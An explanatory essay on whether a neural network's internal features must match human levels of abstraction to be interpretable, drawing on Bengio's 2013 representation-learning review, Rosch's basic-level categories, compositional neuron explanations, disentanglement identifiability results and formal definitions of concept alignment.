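# Must a network's representations match human levels of abstraction to be interpretable?

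## What abstraction means, and what the 2013 review said about it

A deep neural network turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "dog" by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the design, and training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards, often by examining the network's internal features one at a time to see what each responds to. A feature counts as interpretable if a person who has seen evidence about it can say what it responds to and predict its response to new inputs.

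Some people think features are easier to interpret, or interpretable at all, only when they match the level of abstraction of human concepts. They often trace this view to *Representation Learning* by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), a survey published in a journal in 2013 and usually cited by that year.

The level of abstraction of a concept or feature is how much varied detail it groups together. "Animal" is more abstract than "dog", and "dog" is more abstract than "spaniel". Features can match human concepts in vocabulary (which concepts there are), granularity (how broad they are) or relations (how they are connected). They can match in one way but not another. For example, a network with a feature for every breed of dog but none for dogs in general would share part of our vocabulary but not our usual granularity.

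### How a network represents a photograph

An image network receives a colour photograph of a spaniel on a lawn as a grid of brightness values, about 150,000 of them if the picture is 224 pixels wide and 224 high. The first layer computes a list of numbers from this grid, and each later layer computes a new list from the one before. Each list is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. A feature is one unit of a representation, usually either a neuron, which is a single entry in the list, or a direction in activation space, which amounts to a fixed weighted sum of many entries. In networks trained on images, features in early layers tend to respond to edges, such as the line where the spaniel's ear meets the grass, and features in later layers combine these into responses to ears, heads and whole dogs.

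A linear probe tests whether a layer holds a chosen concept. The researcher runs several thousand labelled photographs through the network and records the layer's representation *a* of each. She then fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the sum *w·a + b* is positive for dogs and negative for everything else. If the sum also sorts new photographs correctly, the layer holds the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe finds only the concept she chose beforehand, and its success does not show that the network uses that concept.

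Examining neurons one by one reveals less than one might expect because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A layer with a thousand neurons can have at most a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Any one photograph shows only a few of the properties that photographs can have, so features such as "floppy ear" and "car bonnet" seldom appear together. The network can therefore give them overlapping directions with little loss in performance. A single neuron may then respond to both, and a person who looks at it sees no common theme.

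Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few features at once. For the spaniel, perhaps a few dozen features out of tens of thousands might be active, and a person can then try to name them.

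The idea comes from sparse coding, which Bengio and colleagues covered at length. Sparse coding represents an input *x* by the code *h* that minimises ‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term measures reconstruction error, the columns of *W* form the dictionary, and the second term pushes most entries of *h* to zero. In their survey, *x* was usually the data itself, such as a patch of an image, and the code was judged by how well it helped classification. It worked best when labelled examples were scarce, at fewer than a thousand per class on one set of small photographs. Interpretability researchers apply the same method to another network's activations, and a person rather than a classifier reads the resulting code.

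### What Bengio and colleagues valued in abstraction

Bengio and colleagues open their 2013 review by asking what makes one representation better than another, a question that has outlasted many of the methods they survey. They answer that a good representation captures the underlying factors that explain the input and works well as the input to a predictor. Deep learning composes many non-linear steps to reach "more abstract – and ultimately more useful – representations".

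The 2013 review says that a system can often build more abstract concepts from less abstract ones, and that the more abstract concepts generally stay the same under most local changes of the input. If a spaniel in a photo moves two pixels to the left, the concept "dog" still applies even though many pixel values change. A feature for "dog" must therefore be a highly non-linear function of the pixels. Engineers build some of this invariance into convolutional networks by hand, using pooling units. A pooling unit takes the outputs of one detector, such as an ear detector, at several neighbouring positions and keeps only their maximum or sum, so its output is the same wherever the ear lies in that small region.

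Bengio and colleagues want more abstract features because such features detect categories that cover more varied phenomena, and so "potentially have greater predictive power". They also call a continuous attribute abstract if it is sensitive to only one very specific kind of change. The tilt of a dog's head might qualify, although it does not belong in the hierarchy of categories from spaniel to animal. In a companion paper, *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) likewise argues that more abstract representations tend to be more useful because they carry the semantic content of an image or a sound, separated from the raw pixels or waveform.

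Invariant features discard information. A feature that is the same wherever the dog stands cannot be used to locate the dog, and designers often cannot tell in advance which variations will matter. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish invariance from disentangling. A disentangled representation has separate features for separate factors of variation and keeps them all. In a video of people, the factors might be who each person is, what they are doing and how they stand relative to the camera. An invariant person detector discards all of this. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

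More exactly, Bengio says a representation disentangles the factors if a simple transformation of it, such as a linear one, can predict them, ideally from only a few of its elements. This nearly describes a linear probe with few non-zero weights. As evidence, he cites a network trained on unlabelled Amazon customer reviews, in which some units specialised in the type of product and others in whether the review was positive or negative, though the separation was never perfect. He also describes an artificial task on which every standard method failed. It required a network to detect the objects in a scene and then apply a logical operation to them, such as checking whether several belonged to the same category. Training on the raw images beforehand did not separate the factors well enough, but the task became easy when the experimenters first taught an intermediate layer to recognise the objects.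 Here, human concepts in an intermediate layer helped the network to learn, which is a different benefit from making it easier to interpret.

Bengio and colleagues list ten general assumptions about the world, which they call priors, that can help a learner find the factors. One is hierarchy, the assumption that the concepts useful for describing the world build on one another, with more abstract concepts defined in terms of less abstract ones. A deep network can exploit this layer by layer. Another is sparsity, the assumption that only a small fraction of all possible factors matter for any given input. The spaniel photograph, for example, involves fur and grass but not trumpets. Most features should therefore be zero, or insensitive to small changes in the input, most of the time. Sparse autoencoders depend on the same assumption.

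Neither prior involves a human reader, and neither does the survey's long middle part on individual methods. The survey does sometimes describe what a method has learned. It reports that the directions of change to which one type of autoencoder is most sensitive seem to be small shifts and rotations for images, and swaps of words within a theme for documents. But these directions are then used to train a classifier to ignore them, which reaches an error rate of 0.81% on handwritten digits. The survey also relays a complaint that the features of one early model failed to represent the sharp edges of objects, and the harm it names is poor classification. Its usual way to evaluate features is to train a classifier on them that takes little compute. The survey defends abstraction by its usefulness for prediction and never claims that abstract features are easier for people to inspect.

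Parts of the 2013 review even count against reading features singly. The review favours distributed representations, in which many features combine to represent each concept. Twenty on-off features can distinguish over a million items, whereas a scheme with one unit per item would need over a million units. The drawback, by the review's own definition, is that each feature takes part in representing many concepts. Bengio likewise recommends "anonymous" latent variables, internal variables that nobody has given a human-interpretable meaning in advance, because they let the machine discover structure that its designers did not know about.

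### Natural clustering and the categories people name

Of the priors Bengio and colleagues discuss, the one they call natural clustering comes closest to human concepts. In a space where every possible image is a point, real photographs occupy a tiny part. Photographs of dogs lie near one thin, curved surface, and photographs of cats lie near another. Small movements along the dog surface, such as a turn of the head, still yield a dog. A straight line from a dog photograph to a cat photograph passes through pixel-by-pixel blends of the two, which hardly ever occur among real photographs. Formally, the distributions P(X | Y = i) of inputs X for different categories i overlap very little.

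They also write that the prior is consistent with the idea that humans have named categories because of this statistical structure, "discovered by their brain and propagated by their culture". If that is right, there is reason to expect a network that learns to model images without labels to form features for some of the same clusters that people have named, even if nobody designed it to.

This sentence is suggestive, but it appears in a list of assumptions, with no experiment to support it. "Consistent with" is also a weak relation, since the clusters could exist and people could still name things for other reasons, such as what they eat or fear. Machine learning often involves predicting categories that people have already named, so a network may learn its "dog" feature from the labels and not from any gap between clusters in the data. The prior also doesn't specify how fine the categories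 should be. Spaniels form a cluster inside the cluster of dogs, which lies inside the cluster of animals, and categories at any of these levels would satisfy it.

Psychologists had studied the problem of granularity in the 1970s. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) examined taxonomies of concrete objects, in which each category includes the ones below it. "Animal" is a superordinate category, "dog" a basic one and "spaniel" a subordinate one. They argued that people divide objects most basically at one level of such a taxonomy, and that these divisions are far from arbitrary. Most people shown the photograph on the lawn say "dog", which is a basic category. Basic categories carry the most information and differ most from one another.

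Part of the explanation is cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. Barking is excellent evidence for "dog" but poor evidence for "spaniel", since most things that bark are other kinds of dog. However, cue validity for a single attribute cannot by itself explain the preference for the middle level. Every dog is an animal, so barking is at least as good a sign of "animal" as of "dog". The reverse probability counts against "animal", because few animals bark and animals as a whole have few attributes in common. Members of a basic-level category share many attributes that also distinguish them from neighbouring categories. Later researchers confirmed the preference for basic names in adult speech, identification tasks and children's word learning, but continued to disagree about its cause. One possible cause is that objects in the same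 basic category tend to have the same parts.

Almost four decades before the survey, Rosch and Mervis proposed an idea that closely resembles natural clustering. They suggested that categories come to reflect the correlational structure of the environment in a way that makes them as easy as possible to tell apart. According to Tversky and Hemenway, scholars had once thought of categories as conventions that differed from culture to culture, but later research across languages linked natural categories to structure in the perceived world. That structure consists of correlations among attributes that people notice, and a network that works from pixels may pick up others. Experiments are needed to show whether networks converge on human categories.

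The basic level also varies between people. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) compared how people categorise things inside and outside their field of expertise. Inside it, people used subordinate names as often as basic ones and placed objects in subordinate categories as fast as in basic ones. A spaniel breeder and a passer-by may favour different levels for the same photograph, so anyone who claims that features match "the human level" has to specify which humans.

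A network's layers are also not equivalent to the levels of a taxonomy. In Rosch's taxonomy, each category includes the ones below it, as "dog" includes "spaniel". In the survey's hierarchy, features are built from simpler features. A detector for dogs uses detectors for ears and fur, which are parts of a dog rather than kinds of dog. Going one layer deeper may therefore take a network from parts to wholes without taking it from "dog" to "animal".

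### Later uses of the word

The survey suggests that depth brings abstraction. In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised March 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues argue that depth alone is not enough and that the variety of the training data also matters. Someone who has seen only dogs will sort them by breed. If they also see horses, whales and sparrows, they have to use the same limited number of distinctions to cover swimming and flying, and can no longer separate a spaniel from a setter.

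Their formal version treats a representation as a probability distribution over patterns of on-off features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. Each time the data broaden, a new broad feature enters and the most detailed one drops out. The probabilities then shift so that the average number of bits needed to describe an item stays constant. Repeating this procedure indefinitely leads to the same end point from any starting distribution. The end point is closely related to what they call the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−gm), where *m* is the position of the most detailed active feature and *g* is a constant. They measure how abstract a layer is by its statistical distance from the end point.

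As a test, Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained two families of small networks on increasingly varied images, starting in some runs with handwritten 2s and going on to all digits, letters, clothing and, in some cases, ordinary photographs. In the autoencoders, the distance shrank both as layers were added and as the data broadened. In the other family, stacks of ten hidden layers, it generally shrank too, but at a fixed depth it fell at first and then rose as the variety kept growing. The researchers read this as a sign that depth and breadth of data have to increase together. The networks were tiny by current standards and the images measured 28 by 28 pixels, so the result demonstrates the idea but provides little evidence about large models.

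For reading features, Orientale Caputo and colleagues' definition of abstraction matters more than their experiments. They define abstraction by its statistics, without reference to what the features represent, and their end point is the same whether the data are dogs or letters of the alphabet. Everything specific to dogs is in the weights that turn a pattern back into an image. A layer could therefore be perfectly abstract in their sense even if its pattern of activity alone gave a reader no clue to the subject matter.

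Other researchers use "abstraction" for a property unrelated to breadth. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) takes the term from neuroscience and applies it to concept vectors that stay parallel across contexts. The paper's example uses red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives a vector for shape among red things, and the same subtraction for blue things gives a second vector. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way.

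When a researcher trains a linear probe for shape on red examples and tests it on blue ones, its error rate is roughly Φ(−α‖u‖/2σ), where α is the score, *u* is the blue shape vector, σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error falls as α rises. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, α did not rise steadily during training and levelled off well below 1. The score does not measure how general a concept is. A direction that separates spaniels from poodles would score as fully abstract if it were the same for photographs taken indoors and on a lawn, even though "spaniel" is near the bottom of Rosch's taxonomy.

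## The argument that features are readable when their level matches ours

Bengio and colleagues valued abstraction because it helps prediction. The argument that it also helps people read a network requires premises about the reader, which come mostly from later work on interpretability. With those premises added, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. To read a feature, a person translates it into concepts she already has.
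2. The translation is short when the feature groups things as one of her concepts does, and long when it groups them differently.
3. She has limited time and memory, so she can use a short translation but may not manage a long one.
4. Features that match her concepts are therefore easier for her to read.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, put step 1 in mathematical form. They treat the network's state as a vector in a space E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and neuron activations. Humans think in a different space, E_h, whose axes are human concepts that nobody has fully listed. An interpretation is a function g: E_m → E_h, which need not be perfect. It may leave parts of the network untranslated, and it will never cover every human concept. They build g one concept at a time by training a linear probe on examples the user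 supplies.

The limits in step 3 are severe. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, guesses that most people could work through a linear model with 20 parameters and that few could contemplate a thousand at once. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, build such limits into a theory of interpretability. Their typical user has a fixed vocabulary, a way of giving each word a meaning, and limited time and computing power. They point out that a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" could be well defined and still be impossible for a human to process.

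The argument depends mostly on step 2, which draws on an older idea that understanding something means compressing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) accept this idea with a caveat in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it, so the description has to be short in terms the reader already knows.

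### Three features and the length of their descriptions

Suppose the reader and the researcher share a vocabulary of 1,024 concepts, so picking out one takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Suppose also that each "and", "or" or "and not" joining two concepts takes 2 more bits. Now consider a feature for dogs, one for a fur texture, and one that mixes dogs with car wheels. The mixture comes in two versions, one with a pattern and one without.

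| Feature responds to | Vocabulary | Granularity | Relations | Shortest accurate description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs of every breed | Match | Match with the basic category | Match, if the network also places dogs nearer to cats than to lorries | "dog", 10 bits |
| Short, dense fur on anything | Match for each word | Finer than "fur" | Groups a spaniel with a coat collar | "fur and short and dense", 34 bits |
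| All dogs and all car wheels | Match for each part only | Broader than either part, with no human category of that breadth | None that people recognise | "dog or car wheel", 22 bits |
| 500 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and wheels, with no pattern | None | None | None | A list, about 995 bits |

The feature for all dogs and all wheels matches human concepts worse than the fur feature does, yet its description is shorter. Anyone who hears "dog or car wheel" can predict how the feature will respond to a new photograph. For the version without a pattern, specifying which 500 photographs it responds to takes about 995 bits (log₂ of the number of ways to choose 500 from 1,000), as much as naming nearly a hundred concepts. Even a reader who memorised the list could not use it to predict the response to photograph 1,001, so the feature would still not be interpretable.

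Almost every possible feature is like this. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide a thousand photographs into two groups, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a network's internal states. If there are N states, there are 2^N properties that a state could have, far more than any compact scientific description could cover. They add that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions or noise that the network does not use. Training favours features that work on new data, and a random half of the dogs and wheels would not help classify the next photograph. The count therefore does not show how many features are both useful to a network and long to describe.

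### Whether matching helps, is necessary or is enough

The four steps support the conclusion that a matched feature is easier to read, other things being equal. People often confuse this with two stronger claims, that matching is necessary, so nobody can read an unmatched feature, and that matching is sufficient, so a matched feature is readable whatever else is true of the network.

Matching the reader's level is necessary only if she can neither follow the longer translation nor learn a new concept that would shorten it. It is sufficient only if she can discover the match and nothing else prevents her from understanding the feature. For Barbiero and colleagues, agreement on what the concepts mean is only one of three conditions for an interpretable model. The concepts must also determine the output, so that a model which recognises apples by their being small and round does not change its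 answer when the background changes. Finally, the model must combine its concepts in ways the user can follow, which the thousand-condition rule does not do, even if each condition is familiar.

Each claim also depends on which kind of match is meant. Someone could hold that features must be about as broad as human concepts but deny that people must already have words for them.

### The case for necessity

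At the start of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) come close to claiming that a network's representations must resemble human concepts for us to understand its decisions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. If the representations of strong networks "bear no resemblance to human concepts", they write, our ability to understand faithful explanations of their decisions will be restricted. A faithful explanation reflects the computation that produced the decision. If the program sacrificed a knight for a reason that no chess player had ever thought of, a commentator could say that the sacrifice weakens the opposing king. The audience would understand this explanation, but it would be false, and they would not understand the true one.

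They also conclude that researchers should first check whether a system's representations correspond to human concepts at all, because further investigation is unlikely to be useful if they don't.

This is weaker than it first appears. "Restricted" does not mean impossible, although the paper's introduction goes as far as "severely limited". The condition is also extreme, since it supposes no resemblance of any kind. It doesn't concern any one level of abstraction, because the human concepts the researchers looked for range from a single passed pawn to the evaluation of a whole position. They found many human chess concepts in the network, so their study has no case in which resemblance was absent and explanation failed.

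Ayonrinde and Jaburi address whether a match is necessary through what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Their subject is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal causal mechanisms. A human reader may already understand all the concepts a network uses. If she doesn't, she may still grasp some of the others with effort, translation or a good explanation. Those she could never understand, whatever she did, are "alien concepts", and if the network relies heavily on them, the project of interpretability may be hopeless.

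The strong form of the principle holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form holds this for most of the important behaviour. The principle draws on an analogy with universality in computing, where any universal machine can simulate any other. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand anything that comparable minds can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they do not argue that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class undefined. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds.

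This requires that people could come to understand a network's concepts, whether or not they have them now. So the dispute depends on what "human concepts" means. If it means the concepts people already have, the strong principle contradicts the claim that matching is necessary, because the principle counts important concepts outside C_H as understandable. If it means any concept people could acquire, the claim is nearly true by definition. The definition of "concept" can also decide the question in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, warns against building human readability into the word. It counts any coherent, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept and treats readability as a property of some concepts.

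Researchers can do some scientific work on a feature without having a human concept for it. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. A researcher might locate a representation, measure when it is active and change the network's behaviour by altering it, all without being able to express what it represents. This falls short of interpretability, because she has to run the network to find out how the feature responds to a new photograph and cannot predict the response by looking at the photograph. Still, people may be able to monitor a feature or steer with it even if they cannot read it.

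### Olah's conjecture about stronger models

If matching matters, readability should change as networks improve and their concepts move towards or away from ours. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve of readability against model strength proposed by Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Simple models such as linear regressions are easy to read because their coefficients are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper. He found the image network InceptionV1, for example, more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. He expected readability to rise until about human-level performance and then fall, as models moved on to concepts that were still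 crisp but "quite alien".

The dip and the final fall have different causes. The dip comes from confused features, such as one for an unpatterned half of all dogs and wheels. The final fall comes from features that are crisp but strange, such as one for all dogs and all wheels. Only the final fall is about matching human concepts, and Olah described it as a growing difficulty rather than a sudden limit. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he confirmed that the summary was accurate and said he expected extremely useful abstractions that take "more and more effort to understand". He added that even ordinary image networks had required some of this effort, and that he had learned far more than he needed about telling dog species apart from studying them. Hubinger suspected that the fall occurs only because the human is unaided, and that a person with enough help might still understand the features.

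Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought the evidence weak. More powerful image classifiers seemed to have concepts closer to human ones, but nobody knew in detail how the networks constructed them. When researchers searched widely for the image that most activates a neuron, they got bizarre pictures, which suggested to him that they did not understand what the neuron represented. He also argued that a network could use easy concepts that are hard to find. People find their own concepts easy, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. This counts directly against the claim that matching human concepts is enough to make a network readable. A comparison of two image networks could never have established the curve, and later researchers have used human readers to test how readability relates to capability.

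Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject the idea that larger models will automatically converge on human concepts. They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between model and human concepts, since such systems would by definition do things we do not yet know how to do. That inference is too quick because, as Pierucci and colleagues observe, a system's capabilities can exceed ours and still be recognisable. A pocket calculator does long division better than any of us, using a method that is not alien to us.

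### New concepts and longer descriptions

The most direct objection to the claim that levels must match is that people can learn new concepts. Chess players developed "fork" and "pin" through shared games and discussion, and a few grandmasters have since learned concepts taken from AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues want interpretability researchers to do this deliberately, by coining words for machine concepts. But a new word lets people refer to a concept without ensuring that they understand it. People also learn best when new material is just beyond what they already understand, an idea that Hewitt and colleagues take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. To teach a concept far from anything a person knows, researchers may need to find a long chain of intermediate concepts.

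Hewitt and colleagues still require something like a suitable level of detail. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around a particular table would rarely be useful, and "thing" is so broad that it conveys almost nothing. Similarly, a complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to give understanding, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to help anyone control or trust the program. They say there is no single right level. Useful words fall somewhere between these extremes, and a new word can do so even where no human category existed before.

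A reader can also describe an unfamiliar feature without a new word by combining familiar concepts, as in "dog or car wheel". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes. They searched for formulas that combined concepts from a labelled set of 1,105 using "and", "or" and "not". A formula's score was the area where the neuron was active and the formula was true, divided by the area where either held. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little.

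A score of 0.099 is better than it may sound, because the method itself keeps scores low. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active only at its strongest 0.5% of positions, so even a perfect detector of something that fills 5% of all pixels could score no more than 0.1. They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One neuron's formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". The neuron detected vertical rails, which are an ordinary concept to people, and its formula was odd only because the data had no label for them.

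The search can also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a method that always finds the best-scoring formula under the usual restrictions. They found that when the concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier searches were not the best available. The describer can also vary the granularity, as in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), whose method draws on concepts at several levels of detail and automatically selects the level that best fits each neuron.

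Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but reply that the description may be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what we meant every time, and we could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to think that matching human levels of abstraction helps interpretability, but it gives little support to the claim that matching is necessary wherever a formula of moderate length is accurate.

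### Familiar labels that mislead

Matching may not be enough to make a feature readable, because its label can mislead. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one concept per neuron, the best label for unit 106 was "bullring". Longer formulas showed that it detects sports fields in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields, though not football fields. A reader who trusted the short label would not have expected the unit to respond to tennis courts. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they trained a direction for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the direction also captured suits and ties.

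Labels like these are hard to give up because researchers hope to find human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues cite OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether text was positive or negative. They would rather give its concept a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

A defender can answer that such features never really matched, so they don't show that a real match is not enough. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) requires that concepts with the same name have the same meaning, a condition that researchers have tried to define formally. The reader still needs a way to check that the meanings are the same, and a label coming easily to mind doesn't show that they are.

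Even when a feature matches a human concept, the reader can miss something important, such as why the feature predicts the outcome. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk. In the training data they did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. "Asthma" was a familiar concept and the association was correct, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given those patients less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

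### Different goals and different readers

Lipton uses that case in a wider argument that "interpretable" covers several different properties. People want interpretability so they can trust a model, form hypotheses about causes, judge how it will behave in new conditions or get useful information for a decision. He also distinguishes several ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether we can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

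The matching argument is mainly about decomposability. A network with a million features, each as clear as "dog", would still be too large for a person to simulate, and we could not use the features' clarity to predict whether training will succeed. Post-hoc explanations need not reveal how a model works, and they can sometimes do without named concepts. For example, a diagnostic system might justify calling a tumour malignant by showing a doctor the most similar earlier cases. Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading, especially if designers optimise them to please their readers.

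The reader's purpose also affects how long a description has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants to steer a model crudely may accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. If a feature responds to dogs but ignores hairless breeds, "dog" may be good enough for the first person, while the second would need a longer description that includes the exception.

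Readers differ in language as well as expertise, and languages do not all draw the same distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues cite Russian, which requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), and Korean, which divides the components of motion differently from English. Speakers of some languages also name smells much more easily than speakers of others. People can represent a difference without having a word for it, though. English speakers can see that the sky is lighter than a navy uniform.

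Barbiero and colleagues deal with this by defining interpretability relative to a chosen reader, which could be an expert, a group of people or even another AI system. The four steps still hold under this definition, because they only concern one reader and her concepts. The phrase "the human level" fits it less well. A radiologist might need only one word to understand a feature for a particular kind of lesion, while her patient might need a paragraph, so the same network would be easier for the radiologist to read.

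## When a human concept can name a machine variable

A radiologist may know the right word for a lesion without knowing which of a network's variables it fits, if any. Some researchers have stated exact conditions for when a concept fits a variable, and others have designed networks to meet such conditions.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle which factors a network learns

Researchers who pursued the 2013 goal of disentangling hoped that networks could find the factors of variation by themselves and people would only have to name them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this without further assumptions.

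Suppose the photographs in a collection differ in only two ways, the size of the dog (z₁) and the brightness of the light (z₂). The two factors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) is proportional to e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance. If we sampled u₁ and u₂ instead, and turned the axes back before generating each photograph, every photograph would be exactly as likely as before. Someone who has only the photographs therefore cannot tell which pair of factors produced them. A network that learned u₁ and u₂ would have captured everything about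 the collection, but neither variable would have an ordinary name.

The theorem covers any d > 1 independent factors with density p(z) = ∏p(zᵢ). There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though each new variable depends on all the old ones (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero almost everywhere for every i and j). The result doesn't require normal distributions, though they make the example easier. If size and brightness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, we could convert each to a normal distribution, rotate the pair and convert the results back.

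Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentangling can work in practice. A learner needs assumptions about both the model and the data, and some assumptions are enough. For example, independent component analysis can recover independent factors that are not normally distributed if the data are weighted sums of those factors. Similar guarantees are rare when the factors combine non-linearly, as size and brightness do in the pixels of a photograph.

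Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models. They ran each method at six strengths on seven sets of simple images, with 50 random starting points for each combination. The random start and the strength mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. Disentangled models did not seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks, which had been one of the main expected benefits. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

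### Carrying a name across

Even if a network recovered the true factors that produce an image, a person might not be able to interpret it, because she may not have concepts for those factors. A colour-blind person, for example, cannot tell apart some wavelengths that make a difference to a picture. Marconato, Passerini and Teso therefore define alignment relative to a person's own concepts in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They imagine giving her one knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. If she turns the knob for size and sees one variable change in a way she can follow, she can call that variable "size".

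In their formal version, each machine variable Mⱼ that people are meant to read has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here π(j) picks out the one human concept G that Mⱼ depends on, Nⱼ is random noise and μⱼ is the rule that turns the concept's value into the variable's value. The definition has two conditions:

- **D1.** As long as G_π(j) stays fixed, Mⱼ does not change when someone forces the other factors to change. Every human concept must also have at least one machine variable.
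- **D2.** The average of μⱼ over the noise must always rise as the concept's value rises, or always fall. For g′ > g, either E[μⱼ(g′, Nⱼ)] > E[μⱼ(g, Nⱼ)] in every case, or the reverse in every case.

Some possible variables for the dog photographs show what the two conditions exclude. Size is again measured from the average, so small dogs have negative values.

| Machine variable | D1 | D2 | Could "size" name it? |
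|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × size + 2 | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| −(size)³ | Passes | Passes, since it always falls | Yes, once the reader knows that large dogs give low values |
| (size + brightness)/√2 | Fails | Does not apply, since it mixes two concepts | No |
| (size)² | Passes | Fails | No, since very small and very large dogs give the same value |

The mixture in the third row is the rotated factor u₁. The squared variable in the last row depends only on size, so it counts as disentangled. Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, so their full definition is strictly stronger than disentanglement. In an extreme case, a disentangled variable could encode size by cutting its range into thousands of pieces and shuffling them. The variable would keep all the information about size, but nobody could say what a small increase in it meant.

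Alignment also reduces the number of labelled examples needed to name a network's variables. Translating an unaligned network's variables into ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ examples. For an aligned network, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once is enough to find the variable that goes with it. Ten concepts would therefore take about ten examples instead of up to 1,024.

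One variable per concept is often too strict. A person might give a dog's position as so far across and so far up, while the network stores its distance and angle from the centre of the picture. Both machine variables then depend on both human ones, and D1 fails for each. Marconato and colleagues deal with this by matching groups of variables:

M_J = μ_J(G_Π(J), N_J)

Each group J of machine variables may depend on only one group Π(J) of human concepts, but it can mix the concepts within that group. Polar coordinates meet this condition, as does a set of on-off variables, one for each breed. In place of D2, the average translation must be invertible and simple enough for a person to simulate. This rules out some translations that lose no information. For example, a conformal map, which can bend a grid of straight lines into curves while preserving the angles between them, may be invertible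 but too hard to follow mentally. Grouping "nose shape" with "sky colour" would also make names harder to transfer. Whether a person can follow a translation is a psychological question, which Marconato and colleagues suggest answering with user studies.

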